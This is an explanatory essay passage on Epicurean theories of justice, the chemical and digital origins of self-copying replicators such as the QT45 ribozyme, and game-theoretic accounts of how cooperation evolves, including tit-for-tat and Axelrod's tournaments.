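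Readers often compare this history to the account of the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would be in a war of all against all. Robitzsch thinks the comparison is mistaken, even though Hobbes drew on Epicurean texts. For Hobbes, human nature stays the same, life without a state is entirely bad, and fear drives people to accept a ruler. In Lucretius, the earliest life has some advantages, and people need each other only after their nature has changed. They also form communities well before they have governments, and they do so as families rather than as isolated individuals. Robitzsch prefers a comparison with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that early humans were mostly peaceful, that they changed before they entered society, and that society first developed badly but could be improved by a better agreement.

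Robitzsch is right that the early stages are not Hobbesian, and Aoiz and Boeri also deny that life before society is Hobbesian in Epicurean thought. Lucretius does describe a war of all against all, very close to Hobbes's, but it comes only after gold and kings have appeared and the kings have fallen. Everyone then fights for power until they are exhausted enough to accept law. Asmis notes that Lucretius calls the laws "pacts of peace", which was the language of treaties that ended wars.

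### Epicurus's definition of justice

Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines, 31*, calls natural justice "a covenant for mutual benefit, to not harm one another or be harmed". His word for "covenant", *symbolon*, can mean a token that guarantees something, and Asmis compares it to a seal that guarantees someone's identity. Unlike Epicurus, Callicles, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, uses the same Greek phrase for natural justice to mean the right of the strong to take advantage of the weak. It is odd to call an agreement natural, but Asmis thinks Epicurus could do so because people develop justice through their own reasoning, in response to their circumstances.

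In the thirty-third saying, Epicurus adds that justice does not exist in itself, and is always a pact among people who deal with each other at some time and place. In his view, people without a pact could still do each other plenty of harm, but none of it would be unjust. Scholars usually take the saying as an attack on Plato, who thought that justice was eternal and unchanging, and existed whether or not anyone agreed to it.

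Justice therefore requires both an agreement and a benefit. In the later sayings, Epicurus explains how the content of justice can vary while its general nature stays the same. Suppose two villages share a stream and agree to water their fields on alternate days. Taking water on the wrong day is then unjust, though it would be innocent in a wetter country where nobody needed such a rule. If both villages later dig wells and the rule no longer protects anyone, it stops being just, but Epicurus insists that it was just for as long as it was useful.

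He applies this test to laws as well. A law that does not benefit people in their dealings with each other is not just, however old it is or however famous the person who made it. O'Keefe (2009), in *Justice*, concludes that justice for Epicurus is relative to time and place but not "merely" conventional. A law does not work just because a city chooses it. Aoiz and Boeri go further, denying that Epicurean justice is conventional at all, while Robitzsch calls it a convention that natural facts limit. They differ less than this suggests, since they all think that agreement and usefulness both matter.

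Epicurus speaks of mutual benefit, but his sayings on justice don't discuss whether a law is just if it helps most of a community and harms a few. Presumably the few would have no reason to agree to it. But if they agreed only because refusing would be worse, the pact could still leave everyone better off than having none, so it might count as just even if it was very unequal.

In Epicurus's theory, usefulness explains why people came to have justice and also gives them their reason to keep it. The advantage is that he doesn't need a mysterious extra fact about what people ought to do. But anyone who finds a pact useless, or can do better by secretly breaking it, seems to lose that reason for keeping it.

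### Those who cannot make pacts

According to the thirty-second saying, it follows that nothing is just or unjust in relation to animals that can't make pacts, or to human tribes that were unable or unwilling to make them.

Hermarchus applied this account of justice to the killing of animals, probably in his work against Empedocles, who had condemned it. According to Asmis, Hermarchus says it would have been good to extend justice to animals if humans could have made a pact with them not to kill each other, as they did with other humans. But animals lack reason, so people can't protect themselves by making such a pact with them.

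Hermarchus's argument depends only on what animals can agree to, not on whether they suffer or whether their lives matter. On this theory, a man who torments a stray dog does it no injustice, however much pain it feels. The same would hold for any other being that can feel but can't make agreements, including a machine, if such a machine existed. An Epicurean could still criticise the man for having foolish desires, but that would be a complaint about his character, not about what he owes the dog.

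Babies can't make pacts either. In Lucretius, parents ask their neighbours to protect their babies, so the promise is between adults. This leaves a baby in much the same position as a sheep, which is also safe because somebody wants it alive. Robitzsch accepts that the weak have no guaranteed place in the pact. He sees nothing in the Epicurean view that requires anyone to include them if they threaten nobody and none of those making the pact cares about them. An orphan with no relatives might be in this position.

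Epicurus's view of justice between tribes is at least as troubling. If two tribes make a pact with each other and then raid a third, with which neither has an agreement, they have done nothing unjust by his definition. He could answer that raids lead to revenge, so all three tribes would be safer with a pact. That is often true, but only when the third tribe is strong enough to take revenge, and weak tribes need protection most.

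### The secret wrongdoer

The best-known challenge to this kind of theory is older than Epicurus. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says that many people see justice as a compromise. They think it is best to wrong others without being punished, and worst to be wronged without being able to take revenge. Most people are too weak to get the best and want to avoid the worst, so they agree not to wrong one another. He then tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that anyone with this ring would do the same, which would mean that people are just only because they can't get away with injustice.

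Epicurus seems especially open to this challenge because he says that injustice is not bad in itself. According to the thirty-fourth saying, it is bad because of the fear that those in charge of punishment will find out. He adds in the next saying that a person who secretly breaks a pact can never be confident of escaping detection, even if he has escaped a thousand times. Lucretius says that many people have revealed their crimes by talking in their sleep or while delirious with fever.

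O'Keefe explains that Epicurus was trying to repair Glaucon's version of the theory, in which the weak majority would commit injustice if they could do so safely, and regret that they can't. Epicurus thinks they are wrong about what is good for them. In Asmis's account, the wrongdoer sees the immediate gain but doesn't weigh it against a lifetime of worry.

This reply works quite well against someone who makes a habit of crime. If each theft carries a 1% chance of discovery, a man who steals a hundred times has about a 63% chance of being caught at least once. The reply is much weaker against a single, well-planned crime, because people live calmly with small risks. Ancient merchants, for example, went to sea without constant fear of drowning. Ancient critics complained that Epicurus exaggerated the fear of detection. His own philosophy makes the problem worse. He taught that death is nothing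 to us and that severe pain is usually short, so a pupil who believed him would have less reason than most people to fear being caught.

The reply also doesn't meet Glaucon's challenge, because the ring removes the risk of being caught. Glaucon used it to ask whether people have any other reason to be just. Epicurus could say that no such rings exist, which would be reasonable as practical advice but wouldn't answer Glaucon's question.

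A better Epicurean reply is that the ring offers nothing worth having. The shepherd wants a queen and a throne, but Epicurus thought happiness takes little more than simple food, safety, friends and freedom from anxiety. Diogenes of Oenoanda, a later Epicurean who had the school's teachings carved in stone, wrote that people do wrong because of fear or pleasures. Those who understand desire, pain and death are therefore just without threats, while ordinary people are just, to the extent that they are, because of the law's penalties.

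Asmis builds her account of the virtue of justice on this difference. She defines the virtue as an unfailing disposition to keep pacts, acquired by fully understanding why pacts are beneficial. People who have it don't need penalties, but they still need pacts to know what they must not do to others. Their reward is the greatest possible freedom from distress. This fits a saying attributed to Epicurus, that laws exist for the wise, to keep them from suffering injustice rather than from committing it.

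Asmis shows that pacts and virtue can belong to a single theory in which pleasure is the only final goal. It's less clear that this goal can justify keeping pacts without fail. Suppose a wise Epicurean is starving and is certain he could take a loaf from a rich man's kitchen without anyone ever knowing. He can't stop wanting food, and fear gives him no reason to hold back. Asmis could answer that he is better off as the kind of person who never breaks a pact. But this is a reason to become that kind of person, and it may not be a reason to leave the loaf. Plato answered Glaucon that injustice damages the soul of whoever commits it, even if nobody finds out. Epicurus could not say this, because he had denied that injustice is bad in itself.

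## How can selection begin with chance chemistry?

Lucretius began his history of justice with people who had grown out of the soil. The modern account has to start much earlier, with the claim that chance chemistry produced replicators. Selection can't explain this step because it only works on things that already copy themselves.

In living cells, DNA stores the instructions for making proteins, and proteins copy DNA. Highfield's *In the beginning* compares DNA to a recipe book and proteins to a chef who follows the recipes. Neither is much use without the other, and it would be an enormous coincidence if both had formed in the same puddle. Spiegelman's RNA strands avoided this problem only because a viral enzyme copied them.

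In the dice example, keeping the sixes stands for inheritance, which did not exist before copying did. The first replicator therefore had to come from something more like a single throw. How unlikely that was depends largely on how simple a replicator can be.

### Genes first or metabolism first

According to genetics-first accounts, life began with a molecule that carried information and copied itself. The usual candidate is RNA, a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, labeled A, C, G and U. A pairs with U, and C pairs with G. Loose nucleotides can therefore line up opposite their partners on an existing strand, and if something links them together, they form a new, complementary strand. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2016), copying AACU produces UUGA, and copying UUGA produces AACU again, so a strand needs two rounds of copying to reproduce itself.

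RNA can also do some of the work that proteins do. The letters of a strand can pair with each other and fold the strand into a shape, and some of these shapes speed up chemical reactions. Biologists call such strands ribozymes. If a ribozyme could copy RNA, including its own sequence, the same molecule would both store the instructions and copy them. According to the Salk Institute's *Modeling the origins of life* (2024), Leslie Orgel was among the scientists who proposed in the 1960s that life began this way, in what biologists now call the RNA world.

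In metabolism-first accounts, chemical reactions that kept themselves going came before genes. These accounts rely on autocatalysis, in which a reaction produces its own catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction without being used up. The more of this product there is, the faster it forms. In an autocatalytic network, substances speed up one another's production. If A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A, the three can multiply together although none copies itself.

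The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued in 1986 that such networks are almost bound to form in a varied enough mixture. Suppose each kind of molecule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of speeding up the production of any other. In a mixture of 100 kinds, each has 0.1 helpers on average, so most have none. In a mixture of 10,000 kinds, each has about ten on average, and almost all have at least one. A chain traced from a molecule to its helper, then to that helper's helper, and so on, will then almost certainly return to a molecule already in the chain, forming a loop.

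The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for the early Earth. If it were one in a billion, 10,000 kinds would be far too few. It's also unclear what a network would pass on. A fire produces the heat that keeps it going, but it burns the same way whether lightning or a match started it. Selection could act on networks only if they differed in ways that lasted as they grew, perhaps because a loop gained a new molecule and then kept producing it. RNA avoids this problem because a changed letter gets copied like any other.

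Tibor Gánti and Freeman Dyson each held that even a minimal living system must combine metabolism with replication (cited in Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*). This seems reasonable, because RNA can't copy itself without a supply of building blocks, and a chemical network without inheritance can't improve much.

### A 45-letter RNA

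Since the 1990s, biologists have made ribozymes that copy RNA, but these were about 150 to 300 letters long. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life* explains why this seemed paradoxical. The first replicator apparently had to be large and complex to do the copying, but such a molecule is hard to copy and very unlikely to form by chance. There are about 10^90 possible RNA sequences of 150 letters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many sequences might work, but only a tiny fraction of all the possible sequences could ever have formed by chance.

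The large ribozymes have improved a great deal, and the best of them can copy a smaller ribozyme accurately enough for a population of the smaller one to evolve. But no ribozyme can yet copy itself from single nucleotides, according to Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement*, a preprint from August 2026. They also point out that all the ribozymes that build RNA from single nucleotides descend from one ancestor, so researchers have explored only a small part of what RNA might do.

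In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) started again from random RNA. They made about 12 trillion strands, each with a random stretch of 20, 30 or 40 letters, and looked for any that could copy RNA. To make copying easier, they supplied building blocks of three letters, called triplets, instead of single letters. They also ran the reactions in ice at −7 °C. Freezing concentrates dissolved chemicals in small pockets of liquid, and the cold helps keep RNA from falling apart.

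In the first rounds, a strand only had to make a single link. The team tethered each strand to a piece of RNA and supplied a short starter strand that carried a chemical tag. A strand that joined the two pieces attached the tag to itself, so the team could pull it out and use it for the next round. In later rounds, strands had to add triplets in the order that a template specified. The team gradually required more triplets and kept changing the template, so that a strand that could copy only one sequence would fail.

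After 11 rounds, the team had three unrelated ribozymes that could copy RNA. They introduced random mutations into all three and ran seven more rounds. A 51-letter descendant of one of them came to dominate. The team trimmed it to 45 letters, which worked almost as well, and named this version QT45, for "Quite Tiny". It could copy many different sequences, including a 33-letter ribozyme that cuts other RNA. The versions of that ribozyme it made from a random mix of triplets could still cut, at about a fifth of the normal rate.

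QT45 had more difficulty copying itself, because it has to fold up to work as a ribozyme but unfold to serve as a template. Triplets attach to unfolded strands and hold them open, so Gianni and colleagues adjusted the concentrations until some strands were open while others stayed folded and copied them. Using a mixture of all 64 possible triplets, QT45 produced its full-length complementary strand with a yield of 0.24% in 72 days. On average, 94.1% of the letters were correct, and 10.9% of the full-length strands had no errors.

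The other half of the cycle is to make a new QT45 from the complementary strand. This is difficult because the ribozyme pairs perfectly with that strand, and neither can do its job while they are bound together. Adding more ribozyme made the problem worse. The team then tried various six-letter pieces, which bind the template more firmly than triplets do, and found one that kept enough of the template free. With this piece and only the correct triplets, QT45 made a copy of itself with a yield of 0.17% in 72 days. Of the full-length copies, 43.4% were perfect, but this can't be compared directly with the 10.9% for the complementary strand because the wrong triplets were left out.

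### What the QT45 experiment leaves open

QT45 carried out the two halves of the cycle in separate reactions. Nobody has yet joined them into a self-sustaining cycle, though Highfield reports that the team is now trying. In a related test, QT45 copied two complementary strands in a single tube, but they were a simpler pair than QT45 and its own complement.

The yields also need to be much higher. About 0.2% of templates ended up with a finished strand, and the mixture contained ten ribozymes for each template, so the reaction made roughly one new strand for every 5,000 ribozymes. In the team's standard conditions, half of the ribozymes break down in about 117 days, so about a third would be lost in 72 days. The self-copying reactions used much less magnesium, which probably slows the decay, but losses would still have to fall more than a thousandfold, or yields rise by as much, before the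 population could hold steady.

QT45 does not make its own ingredients. The team also supplied the triplets, with energy-rich phosphate groups already attached, and the six-letter piece that had to have the right sequence. *What Powered the Earth's Earliest Life* (UC San Diego, 2026) describes a possible source of energy-rich ingredients, a ribozyme that makes GTP, the energy-rich form of the nucleotide G. It makes about ten times as much GTP as the previous version, enough to drive the building of RNA. But GTP is only one of the four nucleotides needed, and QT45 works less well with single nucleotides than with triplets.

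The experimenters did the selecting, by deciding which strands counted as successful and separating them from the mixture. In experiments of this kind, protein enzymes then copy the selected strands between rounds. QT45 is good evidence that a small RNA can copy RNA, but not that selection would have found QT45 without help, since its ancestors couldn't reproduce on their own.

### How many errors selection can tolerate

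Even a self-sustaining cycle wouldn't be enough if the copies contained too many errors. In the 1970s the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for selection to preserve a sequence. Suppose the original sequence has L letters, and each letter is copied correctly with probability q. A copy is then perfect with probability q^L. Suppose also that the original produces σ copies in the time that any mutant produces one, and that mutants never turn back into the original. If the original makes up a share x of the population, its share in the next generation is

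x′ = σq^L x / (σx + 1 − x).

The top of the fraction counts perfect copies of the original, and the bottom counts copies of every kind. When the original is rare, the bottom is close to 1, so its share grows by a factor of σq^L in each generation. If this factor is above 1, the original recovers from being rare. If it is below 1, the original dies out, even though it copies faster than all its rivals. The condition for survival is therefore

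σq^L > 1,

which biologists call the error threshold.

For QT45, q is 0.941 and L is 45, so only about 6.5% of copies (q^L) would be perfect. To persist, the original would need to copy more than 15 times as fast as its mutants. Even if it copied 20 times as fast, it would settle at under 2% of the population. A 150-letter ribozyme with the same accuracy would need to copy about 9,000 times as fast as its mutants, which is one reason finding a short one matters.

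In the experiment, 10.9% of the complementary strands were perfect, somewhat more than calculated. The calculation treats errors as independent, but QT45 adds three letters at a time, so one wrong triplet can put two or three errors in the same strand. If errors cluster like this, more strands have none. At the measured 10.9%, the necessary advantage falls to about 9.

The formula also assumes that all mutants are equally bad, but many mutations are harmless because an RNA's function often depends on the shape it folds into, and different sequences can fold into the same shape. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, took this into account for 305 known ribozymes and other functional RNAs. They estimated that selection could maintain all of them if each letter were copied with 99% accuracy, and most of them even if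 accuracy were below 96.5%.

This is encouraging for RNA in general but less so for QT45. Szilágyi and colleagues assumed that a mutant works if it keeps its shape, and they ignored sites where the exact letter matters. Gianni and colleagues tested nearly all the single and double mutants of QT45 and found that most worked worse than the original. A ribozyme this small has few letters that can change without harming its function. In a model based on these measurements, working variants made up less than 0.5% of the population at QT45's accuracy. At 97.4% accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has reached, the share rose to about 12%.

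The threshold creates a vicious circle, often called Eigen's paradox. More accurate copying seems to need a more complex copier, which needs a longer sequence, which in turn needs more accurate copying. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* divides the proposed solutions into two groups. In one, length and accuracy increase together in small steps, as each slightly better copier makes a slightly longer successor possible. In the other, several short replicators each carry part of the information, which requires some form of cooperation.

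Small steps could work if copiers start close enough to the threshold. In *Thermodynamic Basis for the Emergence of Genomes during Prebiotic Evolution*, Woo, Vijaya Satya and Reifman (2012) used measured copying rates to compare three kinds of replication. They calculated that copying without enzymes is on the wrong side of the critical point, copying by ribozymes is close to it, and copying by proteins is safely on the right side.

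### Self-copying programs

Chemistry is slow, and it is hard to find the first replicator in a test tube. Some researchers have therefore studied the same transition in computers, where they can run a random mixture thousands of times and record everything that happens.

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a digital "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language had only ten instructions, which moved pointers, changed a byte by one, copied a byte or controlled loops. A byte can have 256 values, so most of the random bytes did nothing. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited time, and then split it in two. A program could change its own bytes or its partner's. The system did not score the programs or reward copying.

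In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. To test whether these takeovers came from random programs that were replicators from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found only three takeovers. When they planted a working replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. If replicators in the random soups took over about as often, only 1% or 2% of those soups could have contained one at the start.

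Random mutation wasn't the main cause either. Replicators took over about as often without it, and they still took over in about half of the runs when the order of the pairings was fixed as well. Most replicators therefore came from programs rewriting themselves and each other. In one run, the researchers traced every byte and found that the first replicator appeared around round 2,355. It couldn't handle zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators eventually took over, so selection among replicators had begun without anyone choosing between them.

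Other languages gave very different results. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can in principle compute anything that other languages can, none appeared after billions of program runs. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but still none appeared. When the researchers planted a replicator, however, replicators often took over. As with RNA, length seems to be a large part of the difficulty, though the researchers don't yet have a theory that predicts which languages will produce replicators.

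Cicala and colleagues asked whether programs could evolve to do something useful while also evolving to copy themselves. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate, such as n² + n. The computer tested each program it selected on three inputs. A program that answered correctly had up to a 100% chance of running with its partner, depending on how many steps it took, while one that failed had a 30% chance. A program that passed still had to copy itself.

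Both abilities evolved over a million rounds, but at first copying interfered with calculating. The earliest successful replicators copied two bytes at a time through a long chain of instructions that filled the whole program. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a replicator that needed only a few bytes took over, and that number rose as its descendants filled the free space with code for calculating. The short replicator also took over when there were no tasks, because it survived mutations better, but it spread faster when there were tasks.

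When the researchers reduced the chances of slow programs, many also evolved to stop as soon as they had an answer. A few stopped early during the test but not when they met a partner, using a memory location that held the input during the test and was always zero otherwise.

When the groups were completely separate, they solved only the simplest kind of formula. When 5% of pairings were with a program from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy formulas spread and became starting points for harder ones. Putting the whole population to work on a single task was much less effective, even though it gave that task 32 times as many programs. Evolved copying also took up space in the programs. In a version where the computer did all the copying, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculating, so they solved more of the hard tasks.

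### What the designers built in

The programs that took over in these experiments were not designed, but they ran in designed environments that already had instructions for copying. The language in the first experiment has an instruction that copies a byte, so a replicator only has to put it in a suitable loop. The Z80 has an instruction, LDIR, that copies a whole block of memory. The short replicator in the second experiment depends on LDIR, and one working version takes only four bytes. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and the instructions most like it, programs evolved a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. This loop had still not taken over after ten million rounds, though, when the programs had no tasks to solve.

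Building in a copying instruction may be fair, since chemistry also has useful properties that nobody had to invent. A pairs with U whether or not there is any life. But pairing only lines the letters up, and something still has to link them and then separate the strands. In the computer, a copied byte is ready for use immediately and doesn't stick to the original, so the digital soups leave out the step that was so difficult for QT45.

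The computer also supplies energy and material, so programs don't have to obtain them. Every program runs when its turn comes and always has a full-length space in its partner to write on. Unused programs don't decay, except through mutations at a rate the researchers choose. On the early Earth, strands would have broken down, ingredients would have run out, and other chemicals would have interfered. In the second experiment, the researchers also decided which tasks counted and how much to reward a correct answer.

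The digital experiments and QT45 have nearly opposite weaknesses. People designed the laws of the first digital soup, although nobody selected its replicators. QT45 was subject to ordinary chemistry, but people selected it. The soups show that copying and selection can start without anyone intending them, provided that short replicators exist and conditions are favorable. Chemists would have to determine whether this was true of the early Earth.

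### Was life an accident?

In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), the French biologist Jacques Monod argued that before life appeared, its chance of appearing was close to zero, and that it may have happened only once. He was especially struck by the genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. Cells build their translating machinery from instructions written in that same code, so it's hard to see how either could have come first.

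The biochemist Christian de Duve took the opposite view, that life is almost bound to arise wherever conditions resemble those of the early Earth. He reasoned that life's origin must have taken many chemical steps. If there were a hundred steps and each had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of completing them all would be 1 in 10^100, so most of the steps must have been very likely. This argument is persuasive about most of the steps, but Monod's view requires only one of them to have been extremely unlikely. Kauffman's argument about networks also makes life's origin look probable, if his assumptions about catalysts are right.

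The RNA world hypothesis weakens Monod's argument about the genetic code, because RNA that copies itself doesn't need proteins. The code could then have evolved by selection among RNA replicators. That might still have been difficult, but it wouldn't have required a single improbable event. The remaining question is how improbable the first RNA replicator was.

Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one in 10^16 random RNA strands would form a ribozyme of the same type as QT45. At that rate, about a quarter of a milligram of random 45-letter RNA would contain one. If only one exact sequence worked, it would take around 30 tonnes. By this estimate, their own pool had only about a 1 in 900 chance of containing such a ribozyme, yet they found one, along with two unrelated ribozymes. They therefore suspect that RNAs that can copy are much more common than the estimate for this one type suggests.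 Gianni told Highfield that life could be more widespread as a result.

This estimate covers only part of the problem. QT45 can copy RNA, but its yields and accuracy are too low to make it a replicator. The estimate also assumes that the random RNA already existed. Gianni and colleagues say that 45 letters is approaching the lengths that may form without enzymes, but nobody knows how often RNA that long formed on the early Earth, or whether it ever formed alongside a good supply of triplets. De Duve's view looks more plausible if such mixtures were common, but Monod could still be right if they required a rare series of accidents.

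Life's existence on Earth is very weak evidence of how likely it was to start. People could only find themselves on a planet where life had started, whether that happens on half of suitable planets or on one in a trillion. Life seems to have appeared within about the first billion years of Earth's history, as we would expect if it starts easily. But we would also expect to see an early start if intelligent animals usually take several billion years to evolve, because they would then exist only on planets where life started early. The shared genetic code is also weak evidence for Monod's view, because life could have started several times and one lineage could have displaced the rest.

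If chemists started with simple ingredients in realistic early-Earth conditions, left them alone and repeatedly got RNA that copied itself and evolved, Monod's view would be very hard to defend. Repeated failure would be weaker evidence, because chemists can't run experiments on the scale of oceans or for millions of years.

A second origin of life would be even stronger evidence. Suppose life starts on half of all suitable planets according to one theory, and on one in a billion according to another. If scientists found that life had started independently on the next suitable planet they examined, this would favour the first theory by 500 million to one. Mars is the easiest place to look, but rocks have travelled from Mars to Earth, so any life there could be related to ours. Life with a different chemistry, or on one of Saturn's moons, would be more convincing.

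## How can competition produce cooperation?

Nowak (2006) points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that genomes, cells, animals, insect colonies and human societies all depend on cooperation. Cooperation clearly did evolve, but claim 3 needs an explanation of how selection among replicators could have produced it, because a replicator that uses its own resources to help others should leave fewer copies than one that accepts the help and gives nothing back.

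### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by giving evidence against the other. In the standard version of the game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

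Suppose Ann and Bob play once. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, she does better by defecting, and so does Bob. They therefore end up with 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Selection leads to the same result without anyone reasoning about it, and can make a whole population worse off. Suppose each point is one offspring and players meet at random. If 90% of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6. If only 10% cooperates, the averages are 0.3 and 1.4. Defectors do better in any mixture, so they take over, and the average number of offspring falls to 1.

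Cooperation can only survive if cooperators receive help more often than defectors do, by enough to outweigh what they lose by helping. This can happen if they help relatives, meet the same partners repeatedly, or live in groups with other cooperators.

### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread if the helper's relatives benefit enough. His condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

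rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene because the two share a recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a bird gives up one chick to help its sister raise three more. Then rb is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the one chick it gives up, so a gene for this behaviour will spread. If the birds are only half-sisters, rb is 0.75 and the gene will decline. The bird doesn't have to calculate this, because a simple habit, such as feeding whatever is in the nest, works as long as the nest usually contains relatives. Cuckoos exploit this habit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

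A gene spreads only by becoming more common than its rivals. Helping someone who is no more likely than average to carry the gene doesn't achieve this, however similar the rest of their DNA is. This is why r isn't close to 1 between strangers, even though humans share almost all their DNA.

Hamilton's rule explains a lot of cooperation in nature, and researchers have tested it with evolving robots. But it doesn't explain why an animal would help an unrelated one.

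### When tit-for-tat resists defectors

If Ann and Bob expect to play again, defecting now could leave them worse off later. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that Bob plays tit-for-tat, which means he cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever Ann did in the previous one.

If Ann defects once and then goes back to cooperating, she gets 5 instead of 3 in that round. In the next round, if there is one, Bob defects and she gets 0 instead of 3. After that, they both cooperate again. She gains 2 points for certain and loses 3 with probability δ, so she gains nothing on average by defecting if δ is at least 2/3, which means the game lasts at least three rounds on average.

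Ann could instead keep defecting. She would get 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ), compared with 3/(1 − δ) for cooperating throughout. This beats cooperating only if δ is below 1/2, so it is worse when δ is 2/3 or more. No other plan can do better than the best of these, because Bob remembers only one move. Each time he is about to punish her, Ann faces the same choice between cooperating and defecting again. If everyone plays tit-for-tat and δ is at least 2/3, no rare mutant can do better than the rest.

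The following table shows the average total for the strategy on the left when δ is 0.9, which gives an average of ten rounds.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Universal defection is also stable, so a single reciprocator can't start cooperation, even though reciprocity can maintain it. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 9, while the defectors score 10 against each other.

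A small cluster of tit-for-tat players can invade, however. If a share p of their interactions are with each other, they average 30p + 9(1 − p). This exceeds the defectors' 10 when p is greater than 1/21, or slightly under 5%. With δ at 2/3, the threshold would be about 14%. A cluster of defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players, because defectors get 10 from each other and 14 from tit-for-tat players, who get 30 from each other.

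In 1981, Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that kinship could produce the first cluster of reciprocators, because relatives often live near each other. Once reciprocity was common, it could spread to unrelated partners.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod had already compared strategies for the repeated game by inviting people to submit programs to two tournaments. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe both and rerun the second in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The first had 14 entries and the second had 63 strategies. Each program played against all the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both times.

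A tit-for-tat player can never finish a match ahead of its partner, because it defects only after its partner has. It loses to a constant defector by 150 points to 155 over 151 rounds, the average length of a match in the second tournament. But two tit-for-tat players score 453 each, compared with 151 each for two constant defectors. Tit-for-tat won the tournament because many of its matches went well for both players. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was never the first to defect, retaliated, forgave, didn't try to outdo its partner and was easy to understand.

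The programs submitted to the second tournament survive, but the final code that ran it doesn't, so Knight and colleagues got the old programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which originally came third, won another 31%, so it might have become the famous one if the random numbers had been different. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it also tries to escape cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile.

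Tit-for-tat also had favourable opponents. Many people who entered the second tournament knew it had won the first, and wrote programs that would cooperate well with it. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with 272 strategies, tit-for-tat didn't make the top 16. Researchers had trained eleven of those 16 by computer, and the best strategies seemed to do well partly by exploiting weak ones. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found that none did well in every kind. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can succeed, but whether tit-for-tat is its best form depends on the other strategies in play.

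### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. If Ann and Bob both use it and Ann defects by accident, Bob defects in the next round while Ann cooperates, then Ann defects while Bob cooperates, and they keep alternating. They average 2.5 points each per round until another mistake changes the pattern, possibly to mutual defection. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, then in a very long match the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points instead of the 3 they would get without mistakes. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance of error to Axelrod's tournament, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten and the overall rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%.

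A generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, which ends the retaliation. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, this makes it more stable than the strict version when players make mistakes. But a player who is too generous can be exploited. Suppose Bob forgives a defection with probability q in a game that will almost certainly continue. If Ann defects once, she gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − q. Defecting therefore benefits her if q is greater than 1/3.

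Another strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 points and changes it after getting 1 or 0. If Ann and Bob both play this way and Ann defects by accident, she gets 5 and Bob gets 0, so she defects again and Bob switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. This strategy did better than tit-for-tat in the simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993).

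Win-stay, lose-shift also has a weakness, because it cooperates with a constant defector every other round. The defector gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, which is what two win-stay, lose-shift players each get when they play each other. The defector does slightly better than they do because the 5 comes first and the game may end at any time.

### Why cooperation keeps collapsing

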